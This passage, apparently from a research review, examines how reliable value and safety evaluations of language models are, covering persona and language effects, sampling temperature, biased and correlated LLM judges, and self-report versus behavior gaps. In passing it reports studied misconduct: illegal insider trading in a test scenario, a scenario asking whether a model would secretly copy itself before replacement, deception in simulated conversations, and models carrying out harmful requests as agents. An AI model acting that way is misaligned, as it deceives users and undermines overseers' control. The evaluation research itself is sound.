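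The effect of persona also depends on the value. Llama 4 Scout had a susceptibility of 0.32 for care and 0.34 for fairness, but an average of 0.89 for the other three foundations. Those three would need about seven times as many personas to estimate the average score with the same precision, because the number needed is proportional to the variance. Part of the difference could be a ceiling effect, since without a persona the model already scored 4.1 for care and 4.8 for fairness out of 5.

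Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, found a similar pattern in Schwartz's values. They gave 106 models 625 descriptions of a person's circumstances, which varied in economic pressure, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy. Scores for power, stimulation and hedonism changed most, while universalism and benevolence barely changed. A set of personas large enough to measure benevolence may therefore be too small to measure power.

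### Consistent answers and unstable cultural scores

Early evidence on language was fairly reassuring. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) wrote roughly 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, including translations between English, Chinese, German and Japanese. They measured the distance between a model's answers in each language and a central answer, using a version of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares probability distributions. With two possible answers, this measure runs from 0 for identical answers to about 0.46 for a complete reversal.

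Large models were relatively consistent across translations, paraphrases and related questions. They were at least as consistent as people on paraphrases and related questions, but Moore and colleagues did not test people in several languages. Consistency also varied by topic. Llama 3 scored about 0.4 across related questions on euthanasia, close to the maximum, and about 0 across those on women's rights.

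The most consistent topics may be of little use for comparing models, though, because models are more likely to differ on controversial topics, where their answers are also less stable.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, were much more negative about tests of cultural alignment, which compare a model's answers with those of people from different countries. They gave five models 180 opinion questions and changed only the format, by reversing the order of the options or asking for the text of an option instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, the resulting shifts often exceeded 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the data.

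The two studies disagree partly because they use different reference points for the size of a shift. A shift of 0.12 is small compared with a complete reversal but larger than a typical difference between countries. We can't tell from either comparison whether the test can rank models.

Khan and colleagues also had models act as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach and rate cover letters rewritten in contrasting cultural styles. The standard deviation between the roles' average ratings ranged from 0.06 to 0.37 across six cultural dimensions. Changing the number of points on the rating scale had a smaller effect, from 0.03 to 0.09. An applicant and a manager might reasonably prefer different letters, but studies should still report any role they assign, even an ordinary one.

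Khan and colleagues also tested the exchange rates between human lives that Mazeika and colleagues reported. GPT-4o ranked countries unequally when it had to favor lives in one of two countries, but it chose a neutral option in every comparison when Khan and colleagues added one. The claim that the model values lives unequally therefore depends on leaving out the neutral option. The forced choices can still be meaningful, because a respondent with a slight preference may also choose a neutral option.

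*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* compares instability with the differences between models, which is more useful for ranking them. It adds the standard deviation across runs to the standard deviation across prompts, then divides the sum by the standard deviation between models. This ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 combinations of model and question that could be scored. The prompts varied in tone and in how they described the human respondent the model was to play, but all were in English.

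If the ratio is above 1, a single answer is weak evidence of how a model compares with the others, but an average can still be informative. For example, if a ratio of 2 comes entirely from the prompt, and the 30 prompts are a fair sample, averaging over them reduces the ratio to 2 / √30 ≈ 0.37.

### How a high correlation can hide a change of order

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest correlations between languages. Huang and colleagues gave ten models the 40-item questionnaire in English and in a validated Chinese translation. Each model's two profiles correlated at 0.954 to 0.991, and they conclude that the profiles are effectively the same in both languages.

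That conclusion holds for the broad order of a model's values, but not necessarily for comparisons between models. Consider two invented models:

| | Honesty | Security | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A in English | 5.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Model B in English | 5.2 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Model A in Chinese | 5.2 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Model B in Chinese | 5.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

In English, B scores higher than A on honesty and security and lower on power, but all three comparisons reverse in Chinese. Each model's English and Chinese profiles still correlate at 0.9999, because both models score far higher on honesty than on power in both languages. The models' scores are identical when averaged over the two languages, so the generalizability coefficient for ranking them is zero on every value.

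The simplest check is to subtract each language's average profile across all models before calculating the correlation. A's profile is then −0.10, −0.05 and +0.05 in English, and +0.10, +0.05 and −0.05 in Chinese. The correlation falls from 0.9999 to −1.

Without the individual scores, we can get a rough answer from two published correlations. Let r(self) be the correlation between one model's profiles in two languages and r(other) the correlation between different models' profiles. The first reflects priorities that all models share as well as those specific to the model, while the second reflects only the shared ones. If all profiles have a similar spread and translation does not move any value for all models at once, the coefficient for comparing models' profiles from a single language is

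[r(self) − r(other)] / [1 − r(other)].

If r(self) is 0.97, the coefficient is 0.80 when different models correlate at 0.85, but only 0.40 when they correlate at 0.95. Huang and colleagues report correlations above 0.85 for all pairs of models that don't include Gemini, so their results are compatible with either coefficient.

They also checked how much scores changed when five different models reworded the instructions. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 9.3% for the questionnaire and 2.5% for a decision test, in which models chose between actions that express different values in real-life situations. This supports using the decision test to get a stable overall profile, but it doesn't show that a single decision is less sensitive to wording than a single questionnaire item. Each value has about four items in the questionnaire but appears as an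 option about 6,000 times in the full decision test. If a rewording affects each situation differently, most of these effects will cancel out in the longer test.

The stability of the decisions also helps little in ranking these models, because their decision profiles correlated with one another at 0.99 or more. Huang and colleagues did the language check only with the questionnaire, so we don't know whether the decisions would be as stable in Chinese.

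In practice, the order can change between languages. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Values, Different Languages?*, tested four open models on dilemmas about 12 Chinese social values, such as harmony, patriotism and the rule of law. In each dilemma one action upholds a value and the other conflicts with it. The table shows average support for the action that upholds the value in four of the six languages, before any attempt to steer the models.

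| | Chinese | English | Japanese | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 89.0 | 93.7 | 90.2 | 89.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.0 | 89.0 | 91.8 | 87.3 |
| LLaMA-8B | 87.5 | 88.5 | 87.0 | 81.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.6 | 88.1 | 79.6 | 91.4 |

Mistral comes last in Chinese, 24 points behind the next model, but first in Russian. With models as the objects of measurement and languages as a random facet, the mean square is 78.8 for models and 43.9 for the residual. The generalizability coefficient is therefore 1 − 43.9 / 78.8 = 0.44 for an average over four languages and 0.17 for a single language. The estimated variance component for language is slightly below zero, so testing only for an average language effect would have found almost nothing.

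Without Mistral, the coefficient for four languages rises to 0.83. Most of the interaction comes from Mistral, but with only four models both coefficients are very imprecise. Mistral's low score in Chinese is unlikely to be due to chance, because the evaluation used 2,400 dilemmas. Xu and colleagues note that Mistral learned mainly from English text, so it may have misunderstood some of the Chinese dilemmas or the rating scale. In that case, the score would reflect its knowledge of Chinese more than its values.

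Some studies report only the average change from English. For example, *AIPsychoBench* (2025), which gives psychological questionnaires to models in several languages, found that extraversion scores were 8.2% higher in Russian. Such averages don't show whether the models rank differently in different languages.

### Language effects from the scoring tool

When a model chooses between fixed options, a simple program can read the answer in any language. Free text needs a judge or a classifier, which may treat languages differently.

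*Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (Żatuchin, 2026) analyzed 12,933 answers to questions about brands and their industries. The design crossed 20 brands with eight languages, three providers and 15 prompts, and an automatic classifier scored each answer as positive, neutral or negative. Language accounted for 26.5% of the variance and brand for 1.5%.

Nearly all of the language effect was a difference between English and the other seven languages. The classifier scored 36.5% of the English answers as negative, compared with 0.7% of the answers in the other languages. Removing English reduced language's share of the total variance to 5.1%, while removing any other single language left it between 26.8% and 28.0%. Removing English also reduced the variance between brands by almost half, but the brand share rose from 1.5% to 2.2% because the total variance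 fell by a larger proportion.

English was also the only one of the eight languages in the classifier's documented sentiment training data, which consisted of tweets. The models may have written more critical answers in English, or the classifier may have recognized criticism better in English. Żatuchin concludes that the data can't separate these explanations. The scores are about brands, but a language component in an honesty test with free-text answers would be just as ambiguous.

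Researchers can isolate the effect of the scoring tool by holding the answers constant. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) had eight automatic graders score the same questions and answers in 23 languages, using professional translations. Average ratings differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points between languages on a 1-to-5 scale. Hindi and Hebrew were among the highest rated, and Italian, French and Spanish were among the lowest. The graders generally gave higher ratings in languages with less text on the web.

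This bias is easy to miss because developers usually validate graders by checking whether the graders score the better of two answers higher. Graders could do this more than 90% of the time in a language and still score both answers too high. With one threshold for all languages, acceptance rates differed by up to 43 percentage points.

Even if a judge is equally generous to every model's Hindi answers, it would be misleading to compare one model's Hindi score with another's English score or to apply the same honesty threshold to both. If the judge is more generous to some models' Hindi answers than to others', the models' ranking within Hindi would also change.

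In the charity example from the first section, the model scored 70 in English and 58 in Spanish. Suppose the researchers translate its English letter into Spanish and the judge gives the translation 64. Six of the 12 points then come from the judge or the translation, and the other six from differences in what the model wrote. One letter is too little evidence, but repeating the check across many situations and models would show how much of the language component, and of the model-by-language interaction, comes from the judge.

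## Repeated runs and the models that grade answers

Chance can affect a value score both when the tested model writes its answer and when a judge grades it. Repeated runs average out both effects, but they don't remove error from the choice of situations or from a judge's consistent preferences.

### How one prompt produces different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a number, called a logit, and the software turns the logits into probabilities:

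p(k) = exp[z(k) / T] / Σ exp[z(j) / T],

where z(k) is the logit of token k, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over all tokens j. The software then draws a token at random with these probabilities. A low temperature stretches the gaps between the logits, so the likeliest token comes up more often.

Suppose a model has to answer a dilemma with a single letter, and it picks the honest option 60% of the time at a temperature of 1. The odds are 1.5 to 1, and at temperature T they become 1.5 to the power 1/T. The model picks the honest option 55% of the time at a temperature of 2, 69% at 0.5, and 98% at 0.1. At zero, the software always takes the likeliest token, which is called greedy decoding. The model then scores 100% honest even though it is nearly undecided, and a model that picks the honest option 99% of the time at a temperature of 1 gets the same score.

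A temperature of zero can also change the average. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model picks the honest option 55% of the time in three dilemmas and 5% of the time in a fourth. Its score is 42.5%. At zero, it always picks the more likely option, so its score is 75%. That second figure is of little use to a company whose customers will get answers at a temperature of 1. For models that reason at length before answering, Messing adds that greedy decoding commits the model to one path through its reasoning, which may not represent the answers it would usually reach.

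In the insider-trading scenario described earlier, Libert and colleagues found that changing the temperature moved one model's rate of illegal trading by up to 48 percentage points. They repeated the test six times at each temperature, with 300 runs each time, and the rate varied by 3 to 10 points. Lowering the temperature did not reduce this variation. If these figures are the gaps between the highest and lowest rates, they are about what chance would produce. Six rates of around 50%, each based on 300 runs, would span 7 points on average, and six rates of around 10% would span 4. This chance variation depends on how often the model trades illegally, and temperature affects it only by changing that rate.

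Some developers let researchers see token probabilities, which can replace repeated runs when the answer is a single token. Costa and colleagues used them to calculate how their robustness measure changes with temperature in five OpenAI models. The models ranked in the same order at every temperature in the range studied, although the gaps between them changed in size.

### Why answers still vary at temperature zero

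Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the result. In an example from Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch's size affects the order of the additions. The same batch would always produce the same answers, but a researcher can't control how many other people are using the server.

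These rounding differences are tiny, and according to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) they change the chosen token only when the top two are nearly tied. One different token can then change the rest of the answer. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one prompt on the model Qwen3-8B in five batch contexts, always with greedy decoding. The answer was the same in four, but in a batch of eight it diverged at the 58th token. Messing reports that such effects changed accuracy by up to nine percentage points in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). Value tests may be especially sensitive to these effects, because a good dilemma is one in which a model could choose either option.

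Moral verdicts seem to vary little between repeated runs. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested ten model configurations, some at a temperature of zero, on 100 scenarios three times each. For any configuration, the three verdicts differed in at most seven scenarios. The ethical theory that a model named as its reason varied more, differing in 4 to 22 scenarios.

Researchers increasingly can't set the temperature to zero. Claude Sonnet 5 ignores the temperature setting, according to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models. An error message posted in the forum thread *GPT-5 models* shows that GPT-5 mini accepts only a temperature of 1. With these models, repeated runs are the only way to measure the chance component.

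### What repeated runs leave untested

Suppose a model is honest in 70% of its answers across all the dilemmas a researcher cares about, and its honesty rate varies between dilemmas with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. The researcher can collect 1,000 answers.

| Dilemmas | Runs of each | True standard error (points) | Standard error if all answers count as independent |
|---|---|---|---|
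| 1 | 1,000 | 25.0 | about 1.4 |
| 10 | 100 | 8.0 | about 1.4 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.8 | about 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.4 | about 1.4 |

The error bar of 1.4 points in the first row is correct for how often the model is honest in that one dilemma, but far too narrow for its honesty in general. A test that repeats a single wording has the same problem.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) handled this correctly. Its 1.35 million calls covered only 20 dilemmas, so Huang calculated the intervals by resampling dilemmas and used the extra calls to get a stable estimate for each one. The study also found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning mode off, tended to answer "no" both when asked if it approved of an action and when asked if it opposed it. Its apparent support for the same actions differed by 91 percentage points between the two questions. Repeating only the approval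 question many times would therefore give a narrow interval around a result that the opposite question would nearly reverse.

Repeated runs also can't replace a sample of people, because runs of one model vary around a single judgment, while people interpret the same sentence differently. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) reports that a model at a temperature of 1 gave identical ratings in every trial of some conditions where people's ratings varied.

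How much repeated answers vary depends on the question and the model. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), 19 model configurations rated moral responsibility and related questions about healthcare ten times per condition. The most common rating made up a median of 63% to 84% of the runs, depending on the question. Random choices on a five-point scale would give about 38%, not the 20% the paper uses for comparison, because one rating will almost always come up more than twice in ten random picks. The ratings were still much more consistent than chance. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured consistency by entropy, scaled so that 0 means a model always gives the same verdict. DeepSeek averaged 0.157, compared with 0.043 for GPT-4.1 and 0.055 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some models may therefore need more runs than others.

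### Messing's study of total evaluation error

Messing uses the term Total Evaluation Error for the combined error from items, wordings, temperatures, judges and repeats. The main test of the approach used 36 prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate, three for each of 12 hazards such as hate speech and self-harm. Four models answered each prompt once. Excluding three refusals left 141 answers, which are the study's items. Three judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) then decided whether each answer was safe, eight times for every combination of five wordings of the grading instructions and three temperatures. This produced 50,760 verdicts and cost about 12 dollars.

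The study therefore varied the wordings and temperatures used for the judges. It measures how much the grading varies, but not how the tested models' answers would change if the researcher reworded their prompts or sampled again.

Disagreement between judges about particular answers made up 44% of the variance, while wording and temperature each contributed less than 5%. The judges agreed on most answers and disagreed on a few borderline ones, such as refusals that one judge considered adequate and another did not. When Messing left out each judge in turn, that share stayed between 33% and 45%, so no single judge was responsible for the disagreement.

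The estimated share of safe answers was 94.2%, with a 95% interval of 2.8 points either side. Messing then used a D study to predict how the error variance would change under other designs:

| Change to the full design | Error variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many items | −38.7% | −22% |
| One judge instead of three | +106% | +44% |
| Five more repeats | less than 0.1% change | almost none |

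A much smaller design would have been nearly as precise. Using three wordings and three judges, with no repeats, would cut the standard error by 49% compared with using one of each, at nine times the cost. The full design costs 120 times as much as using one of each and removes only another 3%.

Better judges may not solve the problem. Messing had three groups of judges grade the same 24 answers. Disagreement about particular answers accounted for 60.6% of the variance when the judges were three frontier models, compared with 23.8% for the original judges and 28.3% for three open-weight models. Messing concludes that weak judges are not the cause of the disagreement. This seems right, but with so few answers, a handful of borderline cases could produce the differences between groups. For the original judges, the share was 44% with 141 answers and 24% with these 24.

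Messing also tested ordinary confidence intervals, which reflect only the spread between items. Five wordings, three judges and three temperatures give 45 ways to run the test. For each one, Messing calculated an ordinary interval and a corrected one, then checked whether each interval contained the average over the whole design (or, for the exam, each tested model's own average).

| Test | Ordinary standard error too small by | Ordinary coverage | Corrected coverage |
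|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | 57% | 93% | 93% |
| Safety | 43% | 80% | 93% |
| Political ideology | 41% | 49% | 93% |

In the ideology test, judges rated 150 free-text answers from 1 to 5 for conservatism. A coverage of 49% means that 23 of the 45 nominal 95% intervals missed. So many missed because averaging over answers shrinks the variance from differences between the answers, but not the variance from the judges' overall tendencies to rate high or low. Differences between the answers made up 72.4% of the variance in single ratings, and the judges' tendencies only 1.7%. Averaging over 150 answers reduces the 72.4 to about 0.5 and leaves the 1.7 unchanged.

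More items therefore make ordinary intervals less trustworthy. In a simulation, their coverage fell from 45% with 20 items to 5% with 2,000, because the intervals narrowed around an average that was still off-center. Messing made the effects of wording, temperature and judge equally large to show this clearly, so coverage may be higher in real tests. The 49% could be too high, however, because all 45 versions used the same answers, and a new set would have added error.

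Messing recommends a pilot with at least 30 items, two wordings and three repeats to find the largest variance component. This minimum takes 180 calls and costs less than a dollar. Three wordings and five repeats give usable estimates of the components, but intervals come close to their stated coverage only with at least two judges on some of the items. The cheapest pilot has only one judge, so it would have missed the largest component in the safety test. Including a second judge from the start seems better whenever the answers are free text.

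Messing checked this advice with a pilot of 30 items from the ideology data. The pilot ranked the main components correctly. It predicted the error variance to within 5.8% when judges compared pairs of answers, but its prediction was much further off when they rated answers. Because the pilot reused part of the full data, neither result shows how well a pilot would predict a new study. Messing suggests treating such predictions as accurate to within 20% to 30%.

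Two of the study's limits matter for value scores. First, it covers the error in an average score, not in differences between models. It has no term for a judge that is stricter with one model's answers than with another's, so a researcher who wants to rank models by honesty would have to add a model-by-judge component. Second, the estimated wording component is a lower bound because a language model wrote the paraphrases.

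### Errors that averaging over judges removes

The error in a judge's grade has several parts, and more judges reduce only some of them.

| Part of the error | More judges | More situations |
|---|---|---|
| One judge is generally lenient | Shrinks | Stays |
| One judge misreads a particular answer | Shrinks | Shrinks |
| Chance when a judge grades | Shrinks | Shrinks |
| All judges misread a particular answer | Stays | Shrinks |
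| All judges are lenient | Stays | Stays |
| All judges prefer one model's style | Stays | Stays |

Suppose two models write equally honest letters to the donor, but one writes longer letters and every judge gives long letters 8 extra points. That model will lead by 8 points with one judge or with twenty, and adding judges will shrink the error bar around its lead. A variance decomposition of the judges' grades alone can't reveal the shared bias either, because it attributes a mistake that all the judges make to the answers or to the models.

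Judges do share many mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their decisions with the majority of 100 people. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth

n / [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

independent judges. The correlation was 0.391 on the main dataset, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2. However many similar judges a researcher adds, the number can't exceed 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time. Giving the more accurate judges more weight hardly helped.

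Other panels had similar results. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels, 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. Their errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so a judge from a new family adds more information than a new prompt for an existing judge. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

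These numbers apply only to the fourth row of the table. A correlation ignores each judge's average, so it would stay the same if every judge became more lenient by the same amount. People also more or less agree on the correct labels in these studies, but they may not agree on how honest a tactful letter is.

This doesn't contradict Messing's finding that judges disagree, because judges can disagree about some answers and make the same mistake about others. In another of Messing's tests, nine people judged whether 50 answers favored one country over another. Averaging over the model judges and temperatures raised agreement with the human majority from 76% to 80%. The model judges matched the people on every answer in the third where the models varied least, but on only 55% in the third where they varied most. Disagreement between judges is therefore a good guide to which answers people should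 review, although it won't reveal mistakes that all the judges make.

An average over judges can also fail to describe any of them. When Messing's judges had to choose the more conservative of two answers, Claude Haiku picked answer A 5% to 15% of the time and Gemini 55% to 71%, depending on the settings. The average over all three judges was 34%. In the pilot, the judges also shared a preference for the second answer, choosing it about 81% of the time. Adding judges with the same preference would not have reduced this bias. Alternating the order of the answers and adjusting for position reduced the figure to 66%.

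Researchers need a comparison from outside the panel to detect a shared bias, such as human grades for a sample of answers. AISI's *LLM judges on trial* describes judges that favor longer answers or answers from models in their own family. It proposes a regression with a separate effect for each suspected influence, including whether a person or a model did the grading. The regression corrects only for biases the researcher thought to include, and human graders have biases too.

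An easier grading task also helps. In Huang's study, the tested models stated a decision in their own words, and the judges only had to record which option each had chosen. Two judges from different model families agreed on 99.3% of the answers they both scored. A value test could likewise have judges record what a model did instead of rating how honest it was.

### What an intraclass correlation compares

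In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six classic moral dilemmas, such as whether to steal a drug for a dying spouse, with three kinds of prompt. They used judges to assign the moral reasoning in each answer to one of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to universal principles. They report an intraclass correlation above 0.90 for every model and conclude that models give nearly the same response whatever the dilemma.

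The statistic they describe in the appendix doesn't support that reading. It treats the models as subjects and the dilemmas as raters:

intraclass correlation = σ²(model) / [σ²(model) + σ²(residual)].

This is the generalizability coefficient for a test with one dilemma. It applies to a group of models, so it can't be calculated for a single model. A high value means the differences between models are consistent across dilemmas. The formula leaves out the dilemma component, so the value doesn't measure whether dilemmas change the answers.

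Two invented sets of stages show how far apart stable differences and uniform answers can be.

| | Stable differences: dilemmas 1, 2, 3 | Uniform answers: dilemmas 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2, 3, 4 | 5, 5, 6 |
| Model B | 3, 4, 5 | 5, 6, 5 |
| Model C | 4, 5, 6 | 6, 5, 5 |
| Intraclass correlation | 1.00 | −0.50 |

In the first set, every model moves up two stages between the first dilemma and the third, and the correlation is perfect. In the second set, all the answers are within one stage of each other, but the models have the same average, so there are no stable differences between them.

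Another version of the statistic adds the dilemma component to the denominator, as the dependability coefficient does. A high value then means that a model's answers vary little between dilemmas compared with the differences between models. If the dilemmas are instead the subjects and repeated runs of one model are the raters, a high value means that the model's answers differ between dilemmas, and do so in the same way on each run.

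The published averages also make a correlation above 0.90 hard to explain. The models' average stages range from 5.00 to 6.00, with a variance of about 0.07. Stages are whole numbers, so a model with an average of 5.50, such as DeepSeek V3.1, must have received different stages for different answers. The variance within each model averages at least 0.17 across the 13 models, even if every answer was at stage 5 or 6. After removing the average effects of dilemma and prompt, the correlation for a single answer could be at most about a third. Under the same assumptions, only the coefficient for an average over all six dilemmas and three prompts would approach 0.90, and that is a different coefficient. This check is approximate because the paper's averages are slightly inconsistent with one another.

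Kasat and colleagues have better evidence that the dilemma matters little. The average stage was 5.61 for the dilemma with the highest average and 5.28 for the one with the lowest, and 86% of answers were at stage 5 or 6. But the same pattern could appear if the judges shared a bias, such as putting any answer that mentions rights and dignity at the top of the scale, because this would hide real differences between dilemmas. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that judges may respond to such language, and point out that three judges gave similar average stages (5.35, 5.42 and 5.47). Similar averages don't show that the judges agreed about particular answers, and judges with the same bias would agree anyway. People would have to grade some of the answers to settle the question.

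## Why a dependable score can still mislead

A high generalizability coefficient means another test of the same kind would rank the models in nearly the same order. The score can still mislead if the test measures the wrong thing, covers the wrong situations, or counts good judgment as error, or if the average hides the failures that matter most.

### Repeatable self-description

Questionnaires measure how a model describes itself, so a dependable score may show only that the model gives the same description each time. Earlier studies found a gap between models' self-descriptions and their behavior, but most used questionnaires written for people, which may measure the wrong traits for models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) therefore uses 300 new items about behaviors characteristic of language models, such as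 refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times.

The answers to the direct questions formed five scales: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The scales had excellent reliability by the usual standards, with Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.93 on each and run-to-run correlations of at least 0.965. Contreras then collected 2,500 answers to everyday requests from the same models, and 151 people rated 300 of those answers on the same five scales. The correlation between a model's questionnaire score and people's ratings of its behavior averaged 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18.

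Noisy ratings explain only part of the low correlations between the questionnaire and people's ratings. People's ratings were most reliable for guardedness, where noise would have limited even a perfect questionnaire to a correlation of about 0.78, but the actual correlation was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Verbosity was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40, though with 25 models even that interval included zero. People saw only about 12 answers per model, so the choice of requests may also have lowered the correlations. But a panel of judge models rated all 2,500 answers, and its ratings still had an average correlation of only 0.13 with the questionnaire.

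In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap for Schwartz's values. They used 104 real requests, each with five prewritten replies, and human raters had linked many of the replies to particular values. For each of eight open models, they scored a value by the average log-probability of the replies that express it. Two versions of Schwartz's questionnaire ranked a model's ten values similarly, with an average correlation of 0.74, but the correlation between the questionnaires and the reply scores was only about 0.3. People's questionnaire answers did predict which replies they identified with, so the design of the two methods does not make them unrelated.

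Song and colleagues also reworded the questionnaire items to make the value behind each one less obvious, and the models' answers to items about the same value became less consistent. Some of a questionnaire's reliability therefore seems to come from the model recognizing what an item is about. However, the study compares how values rank within each model, not how models rank on each value. If a questionnaire raised every model's benevolence score by the same amount, the models' order on benevolence would stay the same. Power ranked higher in the replies for all eight models, but for most values the direction of the change varied across models.

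In the study by Jung and colleagues, some tests may even have rated the more biased models as less biased. The study compared a sexism test with the reference letters that models wrote, a racism test with their housing recommendations, and a morality test with their advice on dilemmas. For sexism and racism the correlations were negative, so models that scored low on the test tended to show more bias in the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored low on the sexism test but wrote letters that praised women for their warmth. The comparison covered only 16 models and one task per trait. The negative correlations ranged from weak to strong, and with so few models a weak one could easily be due to chance. Still, there is no sign of the positive correlation that would make the tests useful. The sexism and racism tests correlated with each other at 0.47, but two questionnaires can agree because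 models answer both in the same guarded way.

Researchers could respond by making the type of test a facet: they would give every model both a questionnaire and a behavioral test, then estimate the interaction between model and type. If scores have the same spread on both types, the correlation between them, corrected for other errors, is the generalizability coefficient for a single type. Contreras's five corrected correlations average about 0.15. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a coefficient of 0.80 would require about 23 types of test that differ as much as these two.

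Averaging over types is therefore impractical, and someone who cares only about behavior has no reason to include self-descriptions in the average. A better approach is to treat type as fixed and report a separate score for each type. Even "questionnaire" may be too broad a type. Contreras's 300 items included 60 short scenarios, and the models' order on these was unrelated to their order on direct questions about the same tendencies (average correlation −0.07). Adding type as a facet also helps only if at least one type is close to the behavior that matters.

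### Situations that nobody sampled

D-study formulas predict results for new situations drawn from the same set as the old ones. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that existing tests can't support conclusions about the situations that matter for broad claims about safety or ethics. Their criticism covers any test that gives a model a short description and judges its reply, including the dilemmas of Chiu and colleagues and the pairwise choices of Mazeika and colleagues.

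Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young identify two assumptions behind tests that describe a situation to a model and ask what it would do. One is that the model's reply predicts what it would do as an agent, inside a scaffold. In their example, a test tells a model that a new version will replace it tomorrow and asks whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent would find that news in an email, surrounded by chat about lunch and a fire safety policy. Nobody would ask it a question, and it could choose from all the actions its tools allow. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite studies in which models refused harmful requests in chat but carried them out as agents. They call this evidence preliminary and say the general question is still open.

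The other assumption is that behavior in the tested situations predicts behavior in the rest. The relevant situations are all those where someone might realistically use the agent and it could cause harm, which excludes very little. A few tests can show that a car is safe because it will behave similarly on other roads. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that we can't assume language models behave as consistently, and that a few serious deviations can change the overall judgment of a model's safety.

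A larger test does not solve this. Suppose a model is honest in 90% of written dilemmas but in only 70% of the situations it meets as an agent. Testing it on a thousand independent written dilemmas would give an estimate within about 2 points of 90%, but that estimate would still be about 20 points too high for its behavior as an agent.

Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026), in *ASSERT*, give a related reason for not using generalizability theory. They used ASSERT, Microsoft's software for auditing AI systems, to test for deception in conversations with a simulated user. They chose the judges, simulated users and standards of evidence because each was reasonable, not as samples from a larger set, so they report how the results change from one choice to another instead of estimating variance components. The table shows the percentage of conversations that each judge considered free of deception.

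| Judge | GPT-5.5 tested | Opus 4.7 tested | Grok 4.3 tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82 | 64 | 50 |
| Opus 4.7 | 80 | 97 | 67 |
| Grok 4.3 | 95 | 99 | 97 |

The generalizability coefficient calculated from this table is 0.18 for one judge and 0.40 for the average of three. But the coefficient is a prediction about other judges from the same set, and these three judges are prominent models that the researchers picked, which don't clearly represent any set. The safer conclusion is that the order of the three graded models depends on which of these three judges grades them.

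This reasoning applies less well to the situations. Fogliato and colleagues crossed six kinds of deception with four conditions, such as a user who states a false premise, and had a model write five scenarios for each combination. The model could have written more, so the 120 scenarios are roughly a sample of what it would write, and a researcher could estimate a variance component for them. The result would hold only for scenarios of that kind. Fogliato and colleagues likewise say that more conversations would make their percentages more precise, but that extending them to real use takes a separate argument.

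Researchers can answer much of this objection by stating which situations the set covers and sampling it by strata, which are groups of similar situations whose shares of the set are known. Suppose the charity's records show what its staff ask an assistant to do, and researchers draw requests at random from each group. The results in this example are invented.

| Type of request | Share of use | Model A honest | Model B honest |
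|---|---|---|---|
| Routine letters | 80% | 95% | 85% |
| Staff matters | 15% | 80% | 85% |
| Reports to regulators | 5% | 50% | 85% |
| **Average with equal weights** | | 75% | 85% |
| **Average weighted by use** | | 90.5% | 85% |

Model B is ahead if the three groups count equally, and model A is ahead if they count in proportion to use. Neither average is wrong, but they describe different sets of situations. With W(h) as the weight of group h, σ²(h) as the variance of scores within it, and n(h) as the number of situations drawn from it,

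error variance of the weighted average = Σ W(h)² × σ²(h) / n(h).

For a fixed total number of situations, this is smallest when n(h) is proportional to W(h) × σ(h). For model A, about 67% of the situations should be routine letters, 23% staff matters and 10% reports to regulators. A charity that worries most about the reports would sample more of them and score them separately, because with a weight of 5%, even a failure rate of one half barely affects the overall score.

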